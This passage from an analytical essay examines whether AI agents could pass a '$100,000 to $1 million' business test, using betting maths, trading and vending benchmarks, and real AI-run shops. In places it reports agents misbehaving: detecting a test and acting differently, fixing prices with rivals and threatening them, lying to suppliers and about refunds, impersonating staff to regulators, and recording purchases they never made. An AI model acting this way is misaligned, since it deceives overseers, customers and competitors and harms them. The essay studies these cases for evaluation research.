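3. At $600,000, the gambler stakes $400,000. A win reaches the target, and a loss leaves $200,000, from which the gambler starts doubling again.

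Let p = 18/37 be the chance of winning a bet, q = 19/37 the chance of losing it, and a the chance of success from $200,000. A gambler with $200,000 has to win twice to reach $800,000. From there the gambler can win at once, lose and then win, or lose twice and be back at $200,000. This gives

a = p²(p + qp + q²a), so a = p³(1 + q) / (1 − p²q²) ≈ 0.186.

Starting from $100,000, the gambler needs one more win, so the chance of success is p × a, or about 9.0%. This is slightly below the 10% limit for a fair game. If ten people each played this way at separate tables, there would be a 61% chance (1 − 0.91¹⁰) that at least one turned $100,000 into $1 million.

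Caution makes success much less likely. A gambler who bets $10,000 at a time and stops at $1 million or zero succeeds with probability

((q/p)¹⁰ − 1) / ((q/p)¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.3%.

A gambler loses an average of 2.7 cents per dollar staked, and a cautious gambler stakes far more dollars before finishing. Mathematicians have proved that, for even-money bets at bad odds, no system gives a better chance of reaching the target than bold play.

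Luck is a problem for a test with a money target. If an ordinary seller had a 1% chance of passing by running a shop, an agent with no skill could have a 9% chance by gambling at a casino. Where gambling is legal, winning the money this way would satisfy the wording of the January 2026 post.

### Why the richest entrant is often a gambler

A contest won by the richest entrant has the same problem. Suppose one skilled trader reliably gains 20%, and five gamblers each stake everything on a single spin of separate roulette wheels. The trader finishes first only if all five gamblers lose, which happens less than 4% of the time. The gamblers lose money on average, but only the highest final balance counts.

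Results from AI trading contests fit this pattern. The blog Flat Circle counted 11 such contests, according to ThinkAdvisor. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model was profitable in only two of them. Someone who looked only at the winners would conclude that AI makes money in every contest.

Repeated runs of the same model show the difference between a good best result and a good average. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had agents bet on every matchday of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season at real bookmakers' odds. Each of five models played the season five times, starting with the equivalent of £100,000 and building its own statistical forecasts:

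| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second by best run, almost level with GPT-5.4, but fourth by average return, with an average loss of two-thirds of its money. Of the 25 runs in all, three made a profit and six ended with nothing. The models dated from early 2026, and the bookmakers' margin of about 5% made the task harder.

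A contest also encourages entrants who are behind to take more risk, because coming last is no worse than coming second. Alpha Arena's version with visible rivals did not establish whether models do this. Grok 4.20 won it with only 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418, but Sina notes that nobody can tell whether Grok was responding to its rivals or to the market.

### The Kelly rule

An investor who plans to keep investing for years would choose stakes very differently. In 1956 the mathematician John Kelly worked out which stake makes money grow fastest in the long run. Take a bet that wins with probability p and pays r dollars of profit for each dollar staked. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their money each time, its average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

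G(f) = p ln(1 + rf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Logarithms are useful here because gains and losses multiply. A 50% loss cancels a 100% gain, and the two have equal and opposite logarithms. G is largest where its slope is zero, which gives Kelly's formula:

f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r.

Suppose an agent finds an even-money bet that it wins 55% of the time. The formula gives f = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so it should stake 10% of its money on each bet. Its money then grows by about 0.5% per bet, and it would typically need about 460 bets to reach a tenfold return. Staking 20% would bring almost no growth, because the losses would undo the gains. Staking 100% every time would leave it with nothing after its first loss.

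If the agent gets only 20 bets, it can't pass under the Kelly rule, because even 20 wins in a row would multiply its money by just 6.7 (1.1²⁰). With bold play it would pass about 14% of the time and lose everything the other 86%. Without a limit on the number of bets, an agent with a real advantage could stake small amounts and be almost certain to reach $1 million eventually.

For roulette, Kelly's formula gives a negative stake, −1/37, so the best decision is not to play. In one KellyBench run, GPT-5.4 similarly concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers, and it cut its bets to pennies for the rest of the season. That was sensible, but an agent that did the same in Suleyman's test would certainly fail.

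Grady and colleagues score agents by the logarithm of the ratio of their final money to their starting money, so losing everything counts as an infinitely bad result. Most models discussed Kelly's rule, but many didn't follow it. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton.

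The rule also depends on knowing p, and the models' forecasts were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. An agent that believes it will win 55% of the time when the true figure is 48% will stake 10% on bets it should refuse. For this reason, professional gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

### Repeating the test

If luck gives a 10% chance of passing, five independent runs produce two or more lucky passes about 8% of the time:

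1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.081.

That is only slightly better than the 10% for a single run. Requiring three passes out of five reduces the figure to 0.9%, but it would also fail some good agents. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each run would fail it half the time.

A success by luck also becomes more likely as more teams enter. If ten teams each entered an agent with no skill and ran it five times, there would be a 57% chance that at least one team got at least two passes. If three passes were required, the chance would be about 8%. Each team would need $500,000 to stake five runs.

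These figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs by trading agents often aren't. In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same memecoin within an hour. If five copies of an agent buy the same coin in the same week, they will mostly pass or fail together, and five passes may be no better evidence than one. To make the runs more independent, the organisers would have to hold them at different times or in different markets.

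Live contests can't be repeated exactly, because each trading day happens only once. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that this prevents anyone from checking the results, and that language models can make very different trades between runs even on settings meant to remove randomness. Simulations like Wang's can be repeated, but a model may remember how prices moved. When Wang asked one model how individual shares had moved during 2022, without showing it any data, it got the direction right 75% of the time. Hiding the companies' names and the dates reduces this problem but may not remove it.

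### Limiting losses

Organisers could also end the test when an agent has lost a certain amount. Suppose they stop it at $70,000. In a fair game the average final balance is still at most $100,000, so

P × $1,000,000 + (1 − P) × $70,000 ≤ $100,000, and therefore P ≤ 3.2%.

The limit removes about two-thirds of the lucky passes because a gambler can no longer risk the whole stake. Over five runs, it reduces the chance of two or more lucky passes from about 8% to about 1%.

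A shop would need a different version of this rule. The phone-case agent spends $450 of its $500 before it sells anything, so a limit based on cash would stop it on the first day. The organisers would have to count unsold stock and agree on its value. In trading, a sudden price jump can also take the agent past the limit before its position closes, especially if it has borrowed.

Agents seem able to follow rules about risk. Wang told one model to hold 30% cash when the market looked uncertain or risky, and the largest fall in its account shrank by 9.4 percentage points. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result per position by 0.39 percentage points. None of the 16 such exit rules they tried would have made the agents profitable.

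### Comparing agents with the market

A comparison with a market index removes gains that anyone could have made by buying the whole market. Alpha Arena's first season included no such comparison, so its published returns don't show whether Qwen did better than someone who held bitcoin.

The comparison can still mislead when the models hold a lot of cash. In 2022 all six of Wang's models did better on average than the index fund, which lost 18.6%. But on a typical day they had only 44% of their money in shares, and anyone who keeps half their money in cash loses about half as much in a falling market. In 2020 holding cash hurt their returns. They had 69% of their money in shares just before the crash, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

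Wang therefore separated each return into two parts. The first came from the agent's exposure to the overall market and to certain types of share, such as those of fast-growing companies. The rest, called alpha, might reflect skill. None of the 91 runs had an alpha significantly different from zero, and the average was −2.3% a year. When Wang replaced each share an agent held with a random one from the same industry, the agents' returns ranked at about the 48th percentile of the random portfolios, so their choice of companies added nothing.

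Detecting a modest skill this way takes a long time. Wang puts the typical error in one year's alpha at 7.2 percentage points. If the error shrinks with the square root of time, an agent that truly beat the market by 5 points a year would need about eight years of results to show it. A tenfold return would beat any ordinary index whether it came from luck or skill, so comparing it with an index does little to identify a lucky pass.

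Examining individual decisions gives evidence sooner. In *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), 13 models traded Chinese shares, and the researchers checked whether each trade had evidence behind it, agreed with the state of the account and matched what the agent reported. About 73% of the 1,070 trading points failed at least one check. Grady and colleagues asked experts from betting funds to help write a scoring guide for the agents' strategies. Runs that scored 0 to 5 points out of 52 went bankrupt about 55% of the time, compared with about 8% for those that scored 11 to 18. Part of this link is built into the guide, which gives points for sensible stakes.

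### Excluding trading and betting

The simplest remedy is to count only money earned from selling products or services, as Suleyman intended in 2023. This excludes gains from roulette, leveraged bitcoin and promoting a memecoin. It would also exclude an agent skilled at trading, but such an agent might never appear in a public contest. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk, quoted in ThinkAdvisor, expects that when AI trading strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Traders have good reason to keep such strategies secret, since profits fade as others copy them.

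The boundary between retail and speculation is hard to draw. An agent might buy concert tickets, trading cards or website names and resell them, which is both. The organisers could require it to design its own product, as Suleyman did in 2023, but an agent can gamble with a product too. One that spends all $100,000 on stock of a single toy before Christmas takes much the same risk as the roulette player. If its expected profit is zero, its chance of a tenfold return is again at most one in ten. The organisers would need several runs with different products to tell whether it chooses well.

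## Shops run by AI agents, simulated and real

A shop makes many small sales, so its results are less likely than a trader's to depend on a single lucky bet. Andon Labs has had agents run a simulated vending machine and several real businesses. In the simulation, the best agents now multiply their money more than thirtyfold in a year. But the company's shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm have both lost money.

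### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and one vending machine in a simulated San Francisco, and tells it to make as much money as it can in a year. The business works like this:

1. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them about prices. New emails arrive overnight.
2. It negotiates. Honest suppliers charge as much as they can get, and dishonest ones may quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch.
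3. The goods arrive at a storage room, sometimes late. A supplier the agent relies on may go out of business.
4. The agent uses a software tool to move goods from storage to the machine.
5. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Unhappy ones may demand refunds.
6. The agent pays $2 a day for the location. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

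The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a sensible agent stops reordering in the last weeks. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than a model can easily keep track of, so agents also get tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Andon Labs found that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy goods cheaply, by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers.

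The leaderboard gives each model's average over five runs. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with $15,514.70. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models, with six runs each. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). These are some of the results:

| Model | Average final balance | Return multiple |
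|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18.5 |
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | $63,000 | 126 |

The last row is Andon Labs' estimate, as reported by Epoch AI, of what a strong human strategy could earn. An average shopkeeper might do much worse. The best agent reaches about a quarter of that estimate. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate agents would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of about $970 over GPT-6 Astra is uncertain because it is smaller than the $1,074 margin that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score.

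Every model in the table made more than a tenfold return, but that doesn't mean it could pass Suleyman's test, because one vending machine has a limited number of customers. If Gemini 4 Carbon had started with $100,000 and made the same profit of about $16,000, its return multiple would have been 1.16.

The balances don't include model fees. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol earns 93% as much as Astra for about an eighth of the fees. If the simulated dollars were real, all three models would earn many times what they cost to run.

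Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, although it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index. 新智元 reports that the model identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper that describes it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it haggled so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result. Still, a model that is cautious because it has detected a test might do better in a real shop.

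### Vending machines in offices

In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs launched Project Vend, a trial in which an AI agent ran a real shop in a San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, ran on Anthropic's Claude and managed the small shop's stock, prices and orders for several weeks. The shop lost money at first, partly because of a misguided discount scheme, according to IntuitionLabs.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Together they had sold more than $14,000 of goods, about $2,000 per machine, without making a meaningful profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) attributes much of this to the agents' eagerness to please, since AI companies train the underlying models to be helpful chatbots rather than shopkeepers.

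In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits. The agent mistakenly offered $1,000 of credit for $1,000. After the customer corrected its arithmetic, it agreed to give $50,000 of credit for that price and called this an incredible investment in the business. During the same happy hour, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40 of revenue.

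After a customer questioned whether the business could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that agents often recover when staff or well-meaning customers remind them to make a profit. People also prevented some mistakes. When a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on language-processing algorithms, an agent wrote an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a human reviewer stopped it.

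These customers were probably more troublesome than most. Many worked in AI and enjoyed trying to trick the agents, which usually happened several times a day at each location. Andon Labs accepted some loss of realism because these attempts were a useful safety test.

Petersson says Project Vend later improved. He said that six months after the machine arrived in Anthropic's office, it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and by June 2026 he doubted that humans could do much better. These remarks are weak evidence because Lichtenberg (2026), who quotes them in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, gives no profit figures.

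Lichtenberg also describes a newer agent, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a Fortune conference while about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to break it. Vendo rejected a forged letter on the hotel's letterhead, an improvement on the happy hour. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

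### Andon Market

Andon Market, a shop in a wealthy part of San Francisco, is unusually close to Suleyman's test because Luna, the AI agent that runs it, started with $100,000. Luna handles the finances, orders goods, sets prices, hires staff and schedules their shifts. Customers can speak to it through a telephone in the shop.

After about four months, just under $62,000 remained, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a September 2026 article that draws on reporting by Der Spiegel. That is a return multiple of 0.62, excluding unsold stock. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, or roughly seven a day at an average of $31. Computing alone cost about $26,000. If Andon Labs paid for that separately, the total loss was about $64,000 rather than $38,000.

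Some of Luna's pricing decisions were bad. It charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, although a label underneath gave the normal price as $25. At first it told the staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to phone to ask what each item cost. The staff labelled the goods anyway, though Luna still set the prices. Because the staff overruled this business decision, the shop wasn't wholly unsupervised, and its sales might have been worse if they had obeyed.

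Luna also buys much of its stock from Amazon, where its customers can shop too. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, said Luna still hadn't gotten a permit for the awning and sign, and that a human manager would have gotten one long ago.

Other decisions made more sense. Luna lets local artists and traders sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop, and negotiates the terms with them. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days after the start, mentions consignment deals, in which a shop pays its supplier only once the goods sell, so it is less likely to pay for stock nobody wants. The post reports growing revenue but adds that "novelty brings people in once", and that good products and a good experience have to bring them back.

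### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, hires and manages the baristas and orders the supplies.

The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona sold one customer 300 coffees for $952, as QR codes he could give away, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. If both payments fell within those two weeks, they made up more than a quarter of the revenue.

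Sales then slowed. AP's *The barista is human* (2026), published in May, reported total sales of just over $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the budget left. Some of the spending may have been one-off opening costs, since Mona's first task list included a $13,000 deposit, so these early figures don't show how much the café was losing on day-to-day trading.

Poor ordering added to the costs. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. A barista had to come in on his day off to receive one of these deliveries at 5 a.m. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

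Futurism's *Google Gemini runs entire coffee shop* reports that the agent also bought thousands of rubber gloves, and links the over-ordering to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. An agent may well repeat an order that is no longer in its context window.

Other purchases were useless. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas display such purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

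The café still wasn't profitable on 12 November, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On most days it makes fewer than ten sales, and on many days Mona's computing alone costs at least as much as the café takes in.

### Why simulated profits have not carried over

A vending machine is easier to run than a shop or a café, so some of the gap comes from comparing different businesses. Petersson thinks agents can already run a vending business, but expects an AI-run Walmart in about two years and AI-run health care in about five. For a fair comparison, Andon Labs could give the same model $500 and a real vending machine for a year, and publish the accounts. The simulation also makes several parts of business easier than they are in reality.

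It supplies the customers, for one thing. Claude Fable 5.2 remembered from the paper that each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to the price. A simple rule with these ingredients would be

Q = B × (1 − e × (p − r) / r)

where Q is the number sold per day, B the base sales, e the elasticity, p the agent's price and r the reference price. Take an invented drink that costs the agent $1, with base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of 1. At $2 the agent sells 10 and makes $10. At $2.50 it sells 7.5 on average and makes $11.25. At $3 it sells 5 and makes $10 again. The best price is $2.50, and an agent could get close to it by trying a few prices and keeping notes.

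A real café has no guaranteed base sales. Mona's took about $330 a day in its first two weeks, but by November it was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Many of the early customers were probably curious about the AI and had little reason to return. Andon Labs could simulate this by making base sales start high and fall unless customers like what they get. It could also let one price affect customers' trust in the rest, since somebody who sees a $25 book priced at $48 may distrust every other price in the shop. Choosing how fast the novelty fades would be difficult, though the café's daily sales would be a good place to start.

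Customers in Vending-Bench 2 can demand refunds, which some agents refuse or lie about, but the published rules don't mention anyone like the buyer of the $50,000 credit. It would be fairly easy to add customers who bargain or deceive. A language model could play them, using tricks that people have tried on the office machines. Agents might learn to resist those tricks but still fall for new ones. A realistic simulation would also need customers who make good offers, like the man who paid Mona $952 for coffee to give away.

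Chen and colleagues noticed that simulated suppliers can also be too trusting. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might ask to see an invoice or not answer at all. Luna's post includes a complaint about suppliers who stop replying. Andon Labs could program both behaviors into the simulated suppliers.

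Rent and wages would be the easiest costs to include. The simulated location costs $730 a year, and the agent restocks the machine for free with a software tool. If Gemini 4 Carbon had paid someone $20 an hour to restock it for an hour a day, it would have spent $7,300, nearly half of its profit. Andon Market has a three-year lease and two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. At the same assumed $20 an hour, their wages would be about $27,000 over four months, more than the shop's total sales.

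Computing also costs more in the real shop, where Luna's bill was about $6,500 a month, nearly 100 times the monthly rate for GPT-6 Astra in the simulation. The simulated agent runs for a year on at most about 16 messages a day, whereas Andon Labs told Luna to work around the clock, and Luna also deals with staff, suppliers and telephone calls. Andon Labs already publishes the cost of each simulated run, so it could easily subtract that from the score, but the simulation would need many more interruptions to produce a bill like Luna's.

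Physical work is the hardest part to simulate, because a simulated kitchen contains only what its programmers thought of. They could list the café's equipment and make an agent lose the money it spent on eggs it couldn't cook, but only if they had anticipated that a café might not have a stove. In practice, they can add problems after real agents run into them. Andon Labs did this in Vending-Bench 2, which includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands based on the company's experience with real machines.

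The same method would work for some of the paperwork. A simulated city office could take weeks to approve an awning, and could penalise an agent for impersonating its own employees, as Mona did with two of them in emails to Stockholm's regulators. But the simulation couldn't prepare an agent for a rule the programmers didn't know about.

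## What competition between agents does to profit

The simulated vending machine in Vending-Bench 2 has no nearby competitor, unlike most real shops, whose competitors may soon include some run by agents. Andon Labs built a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, to see how agents behave when they have to share customers.

### Vending-Bench Arena

In the arena, every agent runs its own machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each only on its own final balance. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a small price cut can take many sales from the other machines.

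In September 2026 Andon Labs had three new models play four games against one another. The same models had also run the simulation alone:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with two rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Grok 4.7 made about $1,300 more than Opus 5.5 when each ran alone, but finished $164 behind it in the arena. With only four games, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

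The balances fell less than one might expect with three sellers sharing one seller's customers. Together the three agents ended with about $26,500, far more than any of them made alone. The shared location may have more customers. Agents running alone also earn much less than the $63,000 a strong strategy could make, so they probably miss sales that a rival would pick up.

### Price agreements

Agents can escape a price war by agreeing to charge more. In one arena game, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed on prices with its rivals and charged about 34% more for its main drinks. Suppose three agents each buy the same drink for $1 and sell it for $2. They split 30 customers a day evenly, so each makes a profit of $10. If all three raise the price by 34%, to $2.68, and lose a fifth of their customers, each sells eight drinks and makes $13.44. But an agent that breaks the agreement and charges $2.60 could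 win nearly all 24 remaining customers and make about $38.

Opus 4.8 tried to prevent this with threats. It warned one rival that it and another agent had much larger reserves and would outlast the rival in a price war.

Anthropic's models have differed a good deal in how readily they form such cartels. According to Claude World, a fan site, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

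Starting a cartel doesn't guarantee a good result. In five games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices, but it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5, which accepted none. An agent that stays out of a cartel can benefit from it, because the members' high prices drive customers to it. This may partly explain the result, but Fable 5 also did fairly poorly when it had no rivals.

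Andon Labs notes that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation, and that a model may find price-fixing easier to justify if it thinks no real person will pay more. The same models might collude less in a real market.

Agents can also keep prices high without any agreement. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) tested two pricing agents whose instructions were repeatedly rewritten to increase their profits. The agents' prices became steadier, and their profits moved closer to what a monopolist would make. The new instructions included keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding identical prices. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices but allows them to watch and respond to each other's prices, so profits made this way might still count as made "legally" under Suleyman's 2026 test.

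### How entry removes the profit

In most markets, new sellers are a simpler threat to profit than a broken cartel. If an agent finds a product that sells well, anyone with access to the same model can ask it for a business idea and may get the same one. Others can see the product online and copy it. New sellers keep entering as long as they expect to make money, and each one pushes the price down.

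Economists often describe this with a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each of n equal sellers decides how many units to sell, and the price falls until customers buy them all. Let P be the price, Q the total number sold, q the number each seller sells, and c the cost per unit. If demand is a straight line,

P = a − bQ

where a is the price at which nobody buys and b is how far the price falls with each extra unit. Selling one more unit earns a seller the margin, P − c, but lowers the price of its other q units by b each. The seller therefore stops when P − c = bq. Since Q = nq, this gives

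q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1)), and profit per seller = bq² = (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²).

A monopolist (n = 1) earns (a − c)² / 4b. Each of n sellers therefore earns 4/(n + 1)² of that amount, which is 44% with two sellers and about 3.3% with ten.

The phone-case agent pays $4.50 per case, including advertising. Suppose nobody would pay more than $9.50, and each $1 off the price sells another 144,000 cases over six months. A lone seller's best price is then $7, and its profit is just enough to turn $100,000 into $1 million:

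| Sellers | Price | Cases sold by each | Profit of each | Return multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.00 | 360,000 | $900,000 | 10 |
| 2 | $6.17 | 240,000 | $400,000 | 5 |
| 3 | $5.75 | 180,000 | $225,000 | 3.25 |
| 5 | $5.33 | 120,000 | $100,000 | 2 |
| 10 | $4.95 | 65,455 | $29,752 | 1.3 |

The agent is equally capable in every row, but one equally good rival is enough to make it fail Suleyman's test. Customers benefit most and end up paying $4.95 for a $7 case.

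How many sellers enter depends on the cost of running an agent. If each seller also had to spend $26,000 on computing, roughly what Luna used in four months at Andon Market, the market could support ten sellers but not eleven. If computing cost a tenth as much, it could support 36, each making about $2,600 before computing costs. Cheaper models make it easier for one agent to break even, but they also attract competitors who reduce its revenue.

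Sellers do fairly well in Cournot's model. If customers always bought the cheapest case and sellers never ran out, two sellers might undercut each other until the price reached $4.50 and neither made a profit. But brands, patents and loyal customers can protect a seller for years, which is one reason real companies with many competitors still make money.

A cartel would restore some of the profit. If ten sellers all kept the price at $7, each would make $90,000, about three times as much as before, but that would only turn $100,000 into $190,000. The whole market can yield at most $900,000 in profit, which is what a single agent needs to pass the test, so two agents couldn't both pass even if they colluded perfectly.

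Cartels are also harder to maintain as the number of sellers grows. If two sellers split the monopoly profit, one could raise its profit from $450,000 to about $506,000 by secretly selling more, a gain of 12.5%. With five sellers, one that did this could raise its profit from $180,000 to $324,000, a gain of 80%.

An experiment with up to five copies of a small DeepSeek model fits this pattern. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each number of sellers. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, three took 208, four took 542, and five never reached it. Stronger models might collude in larger groups, but a popular product on a large retail site could attract far more than five sellers.

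### Returns that fade after publication

Finance offers good evidence that profits shrink once other people know how to make them. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 company characteristics that academic papers had linked to higher or lower share returns. An investor could use each one to choose which shares to buy and which to bet against.

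The researchers compared three periods: the years covered by the original paper's data, the years between the end of the data and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the first period would therefore have earned about 7.4% in the second and 4.2% in the third.

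The first drop happened before most investors could have read the paper, so much of it probably reflects luck in the original data. The second drop is better evidence of competition. Returns fell less when the strategy relied on shares that were risky or hard to trade, which suggests that profits last longer when a strategy is difficult to copy.

Shops differ from share portfolios, and the portfolios still earned 42% of their original return after the strategies behind them were published. But ideas may spread faster among agents than they did among readers of finance journals, because an AI company can release a new model to all its customers on the same day. Copies of one model can also make the same choice without communicating, as many did in DXRG's memecoin contest.

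### Why the date matters

An agent could therefore pass Suleyman's test in January and fail it in December without getting any worse. In January it might be the only seller of its phone case. By December nine other people might have given the same instruction to the same model, and each of the ten agents would finish with about $130,000. Anyone who saw only the December results might conclude that the model couldn't run a business.

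A developer that ran the test before releasing a strong model would have an advantage, because no competitor would have an equally good agent. A pass would be real, but customers who bought the model later might not be able to repeat it.

Competition doesn't excuse every failure. Finding a market with few competitors is part of running a business, and a very capable agent might have noticed the other sellers and switched to another market. Competition is also a poor explanation for the failures so far. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has many human rivals, but its agent made mistakes unrelated to competition, such as buying eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

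### Ways to allow for competition

Organisers could score an agent against other sellers who start with the same sum and trade in the same market at the same time. If the agent and experienced human sellers all finished with $130,000, the agent would have matched them, regardless of when the test was run. This method also removes from the score any gain that all the sellers share, such as the extra profit from a cartel that includes everyone.

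In theory, competition can make small differences in ability easier to see. Suppose one of the ten phone-case sellers negotiates its cost down by 30 cents. In Cournot's model, it then earns a profit of about $76,000 and each rival earns about $26,000, whereas a lone seller with the same saving would earn only 12% more. However, GPT-6 Sol's balance was 56% higher than Opus 5.5's when they ran alone but only 30% higher when they competed in Andon Labs' arena.

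The result also depends on which rivals take part, and an agent can rank first by harming the others. Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier so it could influence that competitor's prices. First place may also mean little, since an agent can beat nine rivals and still lose money.

Vending-Bench 2 gives models the same kind of simulated market whenever they were released, so a higher score is better evidence of improvement than it would be in a changing market. Organisers could add competition by making every new model play against the same three older ones. But developers sometimes withdraw old models, and new models could learn how these fixed rivals behave. The simulation would also become less realistic each year as real shops competed against newer agents, so a high score would show that an agent had improved without showing that it could still make money in a real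 market.

A third possibility is to require a new product, as Suleyman originally did. A new product has no direct competitors at first, so the agent starts in the top row of the table, but it would have to stay there for almost the whole test to pass. If the phone-case agent had the market to itself for the first two of the six months and nine copies then arrived, it would make about $320,000 with sales spread evenly over time, a return multiple of 4.2. Organisers would also have to decide what counts as new, since a phone case with a different picture probably shouldn't.

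New business ideas may also fail for lack of demand. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs devise their own businesses and compete for real profit. One of these businesses offers same-day funeral programmes, and its listing shows two sales and a loss of $503.

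## Agents paid in gifts: Truth Terminal and charity fundraising

An agent that can't find customers may still receive gifts of money. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. It received one gift of $50,000, and other gifts made its cryptocurrency wallet worth more than $1 million on paper by late October 2024. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who writes Metatrends, says this proved that an agent can pass Suleyman's test, but he wrongly describes the million as the $50,000 growing twentyfold.

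### How Truth Terminal got its money

Andy Ayrey, a researcher from New Zealand, built Truth Terminal on Llama, an open language model from Meta. According to *Truth Terminal*, a timeline on the forum LessWrong, he had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talk to each other endlessly, then trained Llama on about 500 of their strangest conversations. The training data also included a paper, written with Claude's help, about a joke religion inspired by an obscene image from the early internet. The bot began posting on X in June 2024 and was soon preaching the religion.

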